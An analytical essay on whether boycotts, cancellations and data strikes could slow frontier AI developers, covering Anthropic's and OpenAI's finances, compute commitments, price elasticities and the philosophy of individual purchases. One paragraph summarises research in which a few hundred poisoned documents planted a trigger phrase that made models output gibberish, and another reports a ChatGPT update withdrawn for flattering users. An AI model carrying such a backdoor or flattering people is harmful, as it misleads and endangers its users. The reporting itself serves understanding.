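That would have tripled Anthropic's operating loss, to about $2.1 billion. To make up the whole gap from research compute, the company would have had to cut that compute by nearly a quarter. But the gap is about 1% of the $131.7 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

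The loss is large relative to research compute but small relative to cash because the research figure covers six months of spending, while the cash is what Anthropic had accumulated, mostly from investors. If its managers paid for research out of sales, the boycott would immediately leave them with less to spend. If they drew on the cash instead, it could cover a gap of that size for 47 years, though in practice they have much less freedom because a lot of it already has a use. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, Anthropic had about $69.8 billion of commitments due in the year after September.

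Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, so individual subscriptions brought in a fifth at most. At least half of those subscribers would have had to cancel to cut total revenue by 10%. Revenue would have had to fall by about 43% to create a gap as large as the research compute bill.

Growth further reduces the effect of a one-off loss. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, and at that rate the company would have made up the loss of a tenth of its revenue in less than four weeks. A boycott that also slowed growth would cost the company far more, because each month's shortfall would add to the last.

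### From investors' money to customers' money

Customers have only recently begun to pay for much of Anthropic's research. According to calculations in Tom's Hardware, serving costs, marketing and partners' fees left Anthropic 2 cents of each dollar customers paid in the first half of 2025. A customer who cancelled during that period took away almost no money that Anthropic could have spent on a new model.

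In 2025, Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion and its operating expenses were $12.65 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Leaked accounts also show OpenAI spending more than it earned, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, though Cape Fear Advisors treats these as reported figures because OpenAI has not filed them.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
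|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |

In 2025, investors paid nearly two thirds of the costs at both companies. The share was slightly higher at OpenAI, because about 9% of its revenue came from Microsoft and the Japanese company SoftBank, which are also its investors. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) says that venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and big technology companies had financed the AI race until then. People who said in 2025 that investors were driving AI, whatever ordinary customers did, were largely right about who was paying.

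By mid-2026, customers' payments covered almost all of Anthropic's costs. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* attributes partly to a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

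Meanwhile, thezvi calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. These figures somewhat understate how much Anthropic depends on investors, because others also borrow on its behalf. In one type of deal, lenders finance a separate company that buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and the chipmaker Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, in October. Anthropic doesn't owe these debts itself, but its rent has to repay them.

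OpenAI has not published comparable accounts for 2026. According to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Its costs may have grown just as fast. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $115 billion more than it took in by the end of 2029. That forecast is too old to rely on, but it shows that OpenAI's managers were planning for several more years of investor support.

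So a fall in sales would affect the two companies differently. Anthropic could lose most of the money that now pays for its research. If OpenAI had lost 10% of its revenue in 2025, its operating loss of $20.9 billion would have grown by at most 6%, and it would have had to ask investors for a little more money.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta can pay for AI research without selling any AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $62 billion, both mostly from advertising. Someone who refuses to use Google's chatbot, Gemini, but still searches with Google and watches YouTube helps fund Gemini. They also help fund Claude a little, since Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and committed $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain targets.

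Both companies can also earn money from AI that nobody buys directly. If a better model helps Meta choose which advertisements to show, advertisers pay more, and that extra revenue can cover the model's cost. To reduce that revenue, people would have to leave Facebook and Instagram, which is a much larger sacrifice than cancelling a chatbot subscription.

Even so, Meta's advertising profits may no longer cover everything it wants to build. In the week Anthropic filed its prospectus, Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion from investors. Lenders care mainly about whether Meta can repay them, and its advertising business makes that likely. Shareholders are more exposed if the AI turns out to have few users, so they have reason to object to the spending, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could ignore them.

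A boycott of AI products would therefore put the most pressure on companies with no other business. If it succeeded against Anthropic and OpenAI, Google and Meta, which depend less on AI customers, might end up with a larger share of frontier development.

### Why investors care about customers

Even developers with rich investors depend on their customers. People who buy Anthropic's shares are paying for profits they expect it to make later, and those profits have to come from customers. Anthropic's investors could accept a large loss in 2025 because they expected revenue to grow to something like its 2026 level.

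Those expectations can change quickly, as they did in October 2026. Early that month, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later in the month, they lowered the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to The Paypers. They had learned about its costs as well as its slower growth, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall.

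On 5 November, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 5.5%, its worst day in 19 months, and the chipmaker Nvidia alone lost almost $450 billion in value. Some investors began to value Anthropic at as little as $1.1 trillion. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) links the fall to the Democrats' gains in the congressional elections, which made investors expect closer scrutiny of AI and delays to data centres. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) adds rising interest rates, a weak forecast from the chipmaker Qualcomm, and fear that AI companies were taking on debt faster than they could earn revenue.

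None of these reports mentions customers leaving. AMD, another chipmaker, had just announced that its data-centre sales had more than doubled, and its shares fell by 17% anyway. Investors were reacting to what might happen to the industry. A boycott might therefore frighten investors long before it reduced anyone's sales by much, although the news that frightened them here was mostly about politics, debt and the cost of building data centres.

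The fright also didn't last long enough to stop Anthropic from raising money. It sold its shares on 18 November at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and they closed at about $97 on the first day of trading. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because of worries about AI. Of the $81.3 billion that buyers paid, about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and other companies raised a further $26 billion.

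Investors' expectations could matter more than lost sales. By a rough calculation, if investors had paid a quarter less for the same shares, Anthropic would have received about $20 billion less, or some 14 times the shortfall from losing a tenth of its revenue for half a year. To lower the share price that much, a boycott would have to persuade investors that Anthropic would grow much more slowly for years. A few weeks of cancellations followed by a recovery might instead persuade them that its growth would not slow much.

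Anthropic keeps the money it raised in the sale even if its share price collapses. Amodei wrote afterwards that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The extra cash and the founders' control of the votes both make it easier for the company to delay a dangerous model, but also to sit out a boycott.

### Compute that Anthropic has already ordered

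Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and expected to incur about half of that by the end of 2030.

Anthropic must pay for much of this even if demand drops. Its contract with Amazon commits it to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic spends less, it has to pay Amazon the difference. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

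These contracts make a sudden boycott less effective, and in the short run it might not reduce Anthropic's compute for research. Anthropic would lose revenue, but it would still receive the chips and have to pay for them. It would have little reason to leave them idle, so it could use some for training.

Anthropic could give up some of its compute more easily. After the first months of 2027, it can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, on 90 days' notice. That deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity. Anthropic could also stop making short-notice purchases of compute, like the extra $5 billion it bought in the third quarter because its customers wanted more than it could serve. And it could sign fewer new contracts, which would slow research a year or more later. To limit the compute available in 2028, people may need to lower Anthropic's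 forecasts in 2027.

The contracts also make a long fall in demand much more dangerous for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and it told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. At the end of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic had earned in the previous three months.

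Anthropic could therefore get into trouble without losing any customers if its revenue grew too slowly. Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that a developer has to be careful about how much compute it orders, because if he misjudged the growth rate by a year, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". Adding the proceeds of the share sale to September's cash gives Anthropic over $230 billion, so it is now a long way from bankruptcy. But the quotation suggests that its managers watch demand closely when they decide how much to build.

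Investors' fears could also affect Anthropic through its suppliers. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might not get all the compute it had contracted for if its partners couldn't raise the money to buy chips. Lenders who expected AI use to stall would be less willing to finance those chips, and Anthropic would then have less compute, no matter how much cash it had.

If a boycott forced a developer to save money, its managers would decide what to cut. They could drop a risky training run, but they could also dismiss safety researchers or release a model early to bring in revenue. If the developer failed, its suppliers would still own the chips it used and could rent them to a competitor.

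### What developers learn from users

Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, code and images, most of which doesn't come from their customers. Customers' data is more useful afterwards, when developers teach the model to give answers that people want. OpenAI demonstrated the value of this stage in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It collected tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from customers, and paid people to write and rank answers. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

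Users' data can make a model worse too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers.

People can refuse to supply some of this data, but they usually have to opt out. Researchers at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six American developers in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default. In August that year Anthropic began to ask people with personal accounts whether it could train on their conversations, with the switch already set to "on". Those who left it on also let the company keep their data for up to five years.

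Even people who opt out of training have limited control over their data. They can't remove it from a model that has already been trained on it. OpenAI's policy in 2025 also allowed it to train on a conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if that user had opted out. And without training on any conversations, a developer can still learn from which features people use and when they give up, which people can prevent only by no longer using the product.

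Businesses get better terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in 2025 not to train on business customers' data without permission. Some of those customers evidently care what data a developer keeps, since thezvi mentions data retention problems with Anthropic's Claude Fable model when he discusses its slower third quarter.

The customers who pay the most are therefore mostly not the users who supply the most data. A bank that pays Anthropic $10 million a year may contribute nothing to its training data, while a student with a free account contributes conversations and costs the company money to serve. If all the free users left, Anthropic would save up to $640 million every six months, at early 2026 costs, but it would lose their data and the people among them who might have become paying customers.

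### Data strikes

A data strike is a collective refusal to supply data. People can combine it with a boycott or strike while still using a service. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen studied data strikes in 2019, before chatbots were popular. They simulated a film recommendation service with public ratings, then removed the ratings of different groups of users and measured how much worse the recommendations became. They concluded that data strikes could be effective, and that users have more power over technology companies than customers have over other kinds of business.

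This historical evidence is about a different sort of system. A film service needs ratings from people with similar tastes to predict what someone will like, so it has no good substitute when those people withdraw their ratings. A chatbot, however, can learn to write a polite letter from almost anyone. Extra data also tends to become less valuable as a developer collects more, so a small strike against a company with plenty of data may have no visible effect.

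A data strike by chatbot users would probably have little effect because there are so many of them. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If 99% of them had stopped OpenAI from training on their chats, the other eight million could still have supplied far more prompts than OpenAI used for InstructGPT. A strike might do more in a field where OpenAI has few users, such as a rare language or a specialised profession. If hospital doctors withheld their conversations, for example, OpenAI might have little information about how they work.

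In 2021, Vincent and Hecht proposed another tactic, "conscious data contribution", in which people give their data to a company's competitor instead of only withholding it from the company. In some of their simulations, a small competitor that received data from 20% of users reached 80% of the larger company's best performance. This would help weaken a monopoly, but it is a bad way to slow AI down because it creates another capable developer.

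Later research examined what people can achieve by changing their data instead of withholding it. Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2023) trained a language model more than two thousand times on freelancers' CVs and found that a very small group could influence what the model learned by all altering their CVs in the same way. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number needed was about the same for models of very different sizes. Sabotage evidently takes far fewer people than a strike, but it could make a model more dangerous for everyone who uses it, which would defeat the purpose of demand restraint.

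Website owners have come closest to a real data strike. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that, within a year, the owners of many important sites had told AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to keep out. The restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. But compliance was voluntary, developers could still use older copies or pay for access, and models have improved a great deal since then.

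Developers have also found ways to train models with less help from users. In reinforcement learning on software, for example, a program can check whether the model's code works. The abilities that worry Barnett most, such as building a more capable successor, probably depend much more on this kind of training than on conversations with the public. But the training takes a lot of compute, which developers have to pay for, so people who want to slow it are more likely to succeed by reducing developers' income than by limiting their data.

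## What a withheld purchase changes

When a customer stops paying for AI, the developer loses some income, but total AI use may not fall. Another customer may use the freed capacity, or the customer who left may switch to a competitor. How far use falls depends partly on how prices respond.

### How a market adjusts when buyers leave

If the people who buy a tenth of all AI stop buying it, sellers will have more than the remaining buyers want at the old price, so the price will fall. As it falls, the remaining buyers will buy more and sellers will offer less, until the two amounts match and the price settles.

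The price elasticity of demand, Ed, measures the buyers' response. It is the percentage by which they increase their use when the price falls by 1%. (Economists usually write it as a negative number, but only its size matters here.) The price elasticity of supply, Es, is the percentage by which sellers cut what they offer when the price falls by 1%. Each 1% fall in price therefore closes Es + Ed percentage points of the gap. If the leavers made up a share d of demand, the price has to fall by d / (Es + Ed). The quantity sold falls only by the sellers' part of the adjustment, which is Es times the fall in price:

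Fall in quantity sold = d × Es / (Es + Ed)

The formula is accurate when d is small and roughly right when d is a tenth. This table shows what happens when a tenth of demand disappears and Ed is 1.

| How sellers respond to price | Fall in price | Fall in quantity sold |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (Es = 0) | 10% | None |
| Moderately (Es = 2) | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Very strongly (Es very large) | Almost none | Almost 10% |

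In the first case, supply is fixed, like the seats in a concert hall. If some fans stay away, the hall cuts its prices until other people fill the seats. In the second case, the remaining buyers take up one-third of what the others gave up. In the third case, sellers can make any amount of the product at the same cost per unit. They have no reason to accept a lower price, so they make less.

Sellers lose about a tenth of their revenue in all three cases. The concert hall is still full, but everyone in it has paid 10% less. A boycott can therefore cost developers money without reducing the use of AI.

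All this assumes that prices move freely, but the prices of the leading AI models rarely change. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. Weighted by use, the prices of closed models, whose parameters are private, changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. If Anthropic lost some customers, its posted prices might stay the same for months while something else adjusted.

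### When customers are already waiting

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors "customer demand exceeds available compute". In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers facing usage limits and outages, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the outages were driving some business clients to competitors.

A company in this position is like a restaurant with a queue outside. If one party gives up its table, the next takes it. The restaurant serves as many meals as before and, unlike the concert hall, doesn't have to cut its prices, so it loses no money. Suppose Anthropic could serve 100 customers and 120 wanted to buy. If 12 of them joined a boycott, 108 would still want the 100 places, and neither use nor revenue would fall. They would fall only if more than 20 joined. In practice, Anthropic mostly limits how much each customer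 can use, so a departure would probably loosen the limits slightly for everyone else.

Anthropic could also give the freed chips to its researchers. It treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it. Someone who quit Claude because they feared more capable models might therefore free some compute for training one. Normally, the lost revenue would matter more to Anthropic than the freed chips, because customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. But in 2026 the company had plenty of cash and too few chips, so a freed chip may have been worth more to it than its accounts suggest.

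Supply isn't completely fixed even in the short run. Anthropic usually pays more per unit for compute it buys at short notice, so it would presumably drop these purchases first if demand weakened. Capacity can also grow within months. SpaceX's filing in May, which Willison quotes, put Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month, about 40% of what Anthropic now expects to pay once it has the full capacity. So Es is probably small over a few months, but above zero.

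The effect of a withheld purchase should be much larger over several years, because developers order capacity to match the demand they expect. Axios explains that buying too much capacity erodes a developer's margins, while buying too little loses it customers. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says nobody can forecast the right amount, and expects developers to eventually deal with the shortage by raising prices.

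OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity give a rough idea of the long-run effect. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI had annualized revenue of just over $20 billion and about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity. If a million people cancelled $20 subscriptions for good, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year. At the 2025 ratio, that revenue corresponds to about 23 megawatts, or 1.2% of OpenAI's capacity at the time. The estimate is crude because the 1.9 gigawatts presumably includes compute for research, and OpenAI might keep the 23 megawatts for another use.

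The best evidence that lost sales had begun to limit capacity would be a developer ordering less compute than it had planned and blaming weak demand. Before that, Anthropic might relax its usage limits without adding capacity, or stop making short-notice purchases of compute. Its revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, might also start to fall. A fall would be ambiguous, though, because Anthropic has warned that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it. Price cuts are also ambiguous, since Anthropic said its September cuts came partly from greater efficiency and preserved its margins.

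Before blaming a boycott for any of this, we would also want evidence that the boycotted company had spare capacity while its competitors were still short of capacity. Anthropic itself was still short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

Lenders could delay the effect of a withheld purchase. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes deals in which Broadcom or Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if the company renting the chips or the data centre stops paying. That makes the loans safer, so lenders may keep financing new capacity for a while after demand starts to weaken.

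### How strongly buyers respond to price

When there is no queue, the effect of refusing to buy depends on how much more the remaining customers buy when the price falls. Demirer and colleagues have probably made the most careful estimate of this so far, although they call it preliminary.

Researchers compared companies that run the same open-weight model but charge different prices for it. Since the model is identical, a difference in sales is more likely to come from the price than from the quality of the answers. They had 32,539 observations, each covering one company's sales of one model on one day, and they adjusted for speed and for how much text each company's version could handle.

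In the study's first comparison, which mixed different models together, a 1% higher price went with 0.55% less use. That understates the effect of price, because better models cost more and also attract more customers. Comparing sellers of the same model raised the figure to 1.08%. The preferred estimate, which compares sellers of the same model on the same day and allows for each seller's usual popularity, was 1.11%, though the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 1.5%.

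These estimates mostly measure how readily a buyer moves from one seller of a model to another. The formula requires Ed, which measures how much more AI people use in total when all of it gets cheaper. Demirer and colleagues expect Ed to be substantially smaller than these estimates. They also warn that OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to cheaper sellers, so some of the apparent sensitivity to price doesn't reflect customers' choices. Their data leaves out closed models, whose prices hardly vary between sellers, and everyone who uses a chatbot directly.

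*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found an even weaker relationship. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, implying an elasticity of about 0.06. This comparison has the same flaw as Demirer and colleagues' first one, so the true response is very likely stronger. An elasticity between 0.1 and 1 seems reasonable for business customers in the short run.

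*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter data, cautions that customers may respond differently to lasting and brief price cuts. A firm won't rebuild its software around AI for one week of low prices, but it might if it expects prices to stay low. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while AI use grew enormously. Some of that growth came from better models and greater familiarity, so it isn't a clean measure of long-run elasticity either.

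Individual subscribers pay a flat fee, so asking ChatGPT another question costs them nothing extra, and a discount gives them little reason to ask more. They may also get far more from a chatbot than they pay for it. In a preliminary study that used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, Caoui (2025) estimated that each user's monthly benefit, minus the price, grew by $37 to $53 between 2024 and 2025. Someone who gains that much is unlikely to quit or sign up because the price changes by a dollar.

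Refusing to buy AI reduces total use more when other customers respond little to price, because they take up less of what others give up. If the elasticity of supply (Es) is 2 and the elasticity of demand (Ed) is 1.1, about 65% of the original reduction remains. If Ed is only 0.5, 80% remains. But if other customers are already queuing for capacity, they will take what is freed at the current price, however little they respond to price.

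Economists have studied this question for food much longer than for AI. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated that American production falls by 0.91 of an egg when a shopper buys one egg less. For each pound not bought, they estimated a fall of 0.76 of a pound for chicken, 0.74 for pork, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk. These numbers correspond to Es / (Es + Ed), where Es and Ed measure how strongly farmers and shoppers respond to price. Farmers respond about ten times as strongly as shoppers for eggs, and nearly equally for milk.

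The forum discussion *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?* cites a review of 23 estimates that puts the demand elasticity for American poultry at 0.68. Combined with Norwood and Lusk's 0.76, this implies a supply elasticity of about 2.2, close to the middle row of the table.

AI might be similar over five or ten years, but the elasticity of supply is much harder to estimate for a product whose price and quality change every few months.

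### Leavers who switch to a competitor

Suppose 100 people who each pay OpenAI $20 a month cancel together. Seventy switch to Anthropic or Google at the same price, and the other 30 stop buying from frontier developers.

OpenAI loses $2,000 a month, but its competitors gain $1,400, so the frontier developers as a group lose only $600. Only 30 of the 100 people who cancelled stop using frontier models. If Es is 2 and Ed is 1, other customers take up a third of the use those 30 gave up, so use of frontier models falls by the equivalent of 20 people. The fall in all AI use would be smaller still if some of the 30 had switched to an open-weight model. A campaign that counted cancellations would overstate its effect on frontier AI use at least fivefold.

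How much this matters depends on what the 100 people wanted. If they wanted OpenAI to change its conduct, seeing 70 of them go to its rivals may worry its managers more than seeing them give up chatbots. Switching can even be the aim of a campaign. Animal Charity Evaluators expected news coverage of hens' living conditions to raise demand for cage-free eggs and lower it for ordinary ones, which would be a success for campaigners promoting cage-free eggs. But someone who thinks all frontier development is dangerous would not want customers to switch to any frontier developer.

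The 70 is only an assumption, and the evidence on how easily customers switch is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, almost all of its users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Among firms that buy AI through Microsoft's cloud service, they found that more than half used only one model in a typical month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work. This suggests that customers are loyal, or at least slow to switch.

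But none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI had each led the market at some point in the year. Plenty of customers evidently switch for a better or cheaper model. Firms' habits may also be a poor guide to what a person does after quitting on principle, because that person has already overcome the inertia. Some ChatGPT users went straight to Claude after OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

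If compute is scarce, total use might not change at all. When Anthropic is already at capacity, the 70 new customers leave less for its existing ones, and OpenAI can loosen its limits for the customers who stayed. *Demand for LLMs* notes that capacity constraints may restrict how much of the market any one developer can capture. The lasting effect would be on chip orders, since Anthropic would have a reason to buy more chips and OpenAI fewer.

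Refusing to buy AI from one company can also make chips and electricity cheaper for others. Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism*, found that a large shift away from meat would substantially lower the price of corn and lead farmers to grow less of it, because so much corn goes to animal feed. Similarly, if a boycott led OpenAI to order fewer chips, chips would get cheaper and a company it used to outbid could afford more of them. But chipmakers would also make fewer chips, so the other company's purchases would offset only part of OpenAI's cut.

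A change in AI use can look different when measured in money than in tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability. At that difference, a firm that moves from Claude to a comparable open model could double its use of AI and still cut its bill by 80%. Peterson reports a similar gap in OpenAI's sales on Vercel, a platform for software developers. OpenAI's token volume there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at published prices rose by only about 15%.

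### Paying customers and free users

OpenAI counted more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February 2026. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users a few months earlier, so more than nine in ten users had no subscription to cancel in a boycott.

OpenAI saves the cost of serving a free user who leaves. If it is short of compute, it can also give that capacity to a paying customer, which might raise its revenue.

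If a free user stopped using ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose the chance to show that person advertisements. In March, OpenAI said its advertising pilot had reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. That would be less than 15 cents a year for each of ChatGPT's free users. The pilot can't have reached all of them, so the revenue from each person who saw the advertisements was higher, and it will grow if OpenAI shows more advertisements.

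OpenAI also loses a possible subscriber. If one free user in fifty went on to pay $20 a month for a year, subscriptions would bring in an average of $4.80 per free user, far more than advertisements would at the pilot's rate. The one-in-fifty rate is made up, but it illustrates why a developer might be glad to serve people who cost it money today. User numbers also help a company persuade investors that it will grow, so several straight months of falling weekly ChatGPT users could damage OpenAI more than the lost advertising.

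In the short run, a developer would least like to lose a customer who pays every month and rarely opens the app. If that customer cancels, the developer loses $20 a month and frees almost no compute. A subscriber who runs agents all day on a flat fee may cost more to serve than they pay, so the developer could be better off financially without them.

A boycotter who cancelled their subscription and then used the free version as much as possible would use up some of OpenAI's compute, but would also give the company data, an audience for advertisers and another user to count. They would be using more AI, which conflicts with the aim of restraint.

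### Whether one person's purchase matters

A single subscriber might still wonder whether cancelling makes any difference, since OpenAI won't change its plans over $20 a month. Philosophers have argued for decades about the same problem in other markets, usually using the example of buying chicken.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases have no effect, but every 25th leads the farm to raise another 25 chickens. A shopper can't tell which purchase theirs will be, so they have a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, which averages out to one chicken. The average is the same for a crate of 100, where the shopper has a 1 in 100 chance of affecting 100 chickens. Kagan assumes that a chicken on a factory farm suffers more than the shopper enjoys eating it, and concludes that the shopper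 shouldn't buy it.

(Norwood and Lusk's figures suggest that the expected effect is about three quarters of a chicken, since other shoppers buy some of what this one declines. This hardly affects the argument.)

The same reasoning applies to data centres. Suppose a developer gains 10,000 customers a day and decides every 90 days whether it has gained enough to order another data centre. It gains 900,000 customers between decisions, so one missing customer has roughly a 1 in 900,000 chance of leaving it just short. That would delay the order by 90 days, so the expected delay is about nine seconds.

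Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks this kind of argument gets the probability wrong. In his main example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, buying a shirt should lead Richard to print about one more. But anyone who knows his sales history knows that the purchase has almost no chance of being number 18,001, so its expected effect is close to zero.

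Budolfson argues that real supply chains have reserves at every stage that absorb one person's choice. Supermarkets throw out unsold meat or sell it for dog food. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly based on their land, their finances and the price of feed, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle would barely affect them. The reserves can be small, as long as people can rely on them. He makes a similar point about electricity. When someone switches off the lights at home, the effect on a large grid is too small for the power company to detect, and the change on the meter disappears when the company rounds its totals.

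One reply is that a reserve moves the threshold without removing it. The forum post *Two inadequate arguments against moral vegetarianism* describes a supermarket that expects to sell 100 steaks a day and stocks 110 to be safe. If sales fall far enough, it will notice the waste and stock fewer. The number it stocks still depends on the number it expects to sell, whether it keeps a reserve of 10% or 100%. *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) defends the effect of individual choices by arguing that farms compete too hard to ignore changes in demand.

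The supermarket example shows that thresholds exist. Budolfson accepts this but denies that a shopper is likely to be near one. He is right about Richard, whose sales have stayed in the same range for years. But if those sales were doubling every year, Richard would soon pass 18,000, and each shirt he sold would get him there slightly sooner. Frontier developers are much more like a Richard whose sales are growing. They keep ordering capacity as they grow, so losing a customer could slightly delay an order.

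Budolfson's objection is stronger while compute is scarce. He says people should use what they know about a market instead of assuming that they might be at a threshold, and they know that Anthropic has other customers waiting. Those customers buffer Anthropic against a cancellation, much as Richard's unsold shirts buffer him against small changes in demand. So Budolfson seems closer to the truth about a cancellation's effect over the next few months, and Kagan about its effect over several years.

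The two markets also differ in how directly the buyer's money reaches the producer. Budolfson suggests that one person's purchase of a chicken may never affect the farm's revenue, because a supermarket and a wholesaler stand between the buyer and the farm. A ChatGPT subscriber often pays OpenAI directly, so cancelling reduces the company's revenue by $20 a month unless someone else subscribes instead. It is unclear whether OpenAI would do anything differently without the $20. At its 2025 ratio of revenue to computing capacity, one subscription corresponds to about 23 watts, roughly enough to power two or three LED bulbs.

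The effects of 23 watts of AI are also harder to identify than the suffering of one chicken. If a farm raises one fewer chicken, one fewer animal suffers, whatever happens to the rest. Someone who boycotts OpenAI to prevent a catastrophe hopes to affect a single event, and delaying a data centre order by nine seconds would almost certainly not affect it. In principle, as Kagan could answer, even a tiny chance of preventing something terrible may be worth $20, but nobody can estimate the chance well enough to calculate whether it is. The boycotter also loses whatever the subscription was worth to them.

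People may have reasons to abstain from buying AI services that don't depend on how much abstaining changes. Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, proposes that being vegan can be morally good without being a duty, for example as an expression of virtue. Someone could take the same view of giving up ChatGPT.

Whether a single withheld purchase changes anything is mostly a puzzle about small buyers. If one of Anthropic's five biggest customers left, the company would have to revise its forecasts, even if other customers were waiting.

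## How freely people and organisations adopt AI

People can refuse to buy a product only if they can do without it. A person who cancels ChatGPT may still have to use an AI tool at work, see AI summaries above search results, and compete for jobs with people who use AI to write their applications. If most AI use is this hard for individuals to avoid, those who want to limit demand would do better to appeal to employers and software companies than to individual customers.

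### How much AI people use

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, and more than 100 million people paid for it, according to OpenAI figures reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The number of weekly users was 50% higher than in October 2025.

Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American firms were using AI on 3 May. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* gives a figure of 88% from the consulting firm's 2025 worldwide survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from late 2025, whose estimates range from 18% to 78%.

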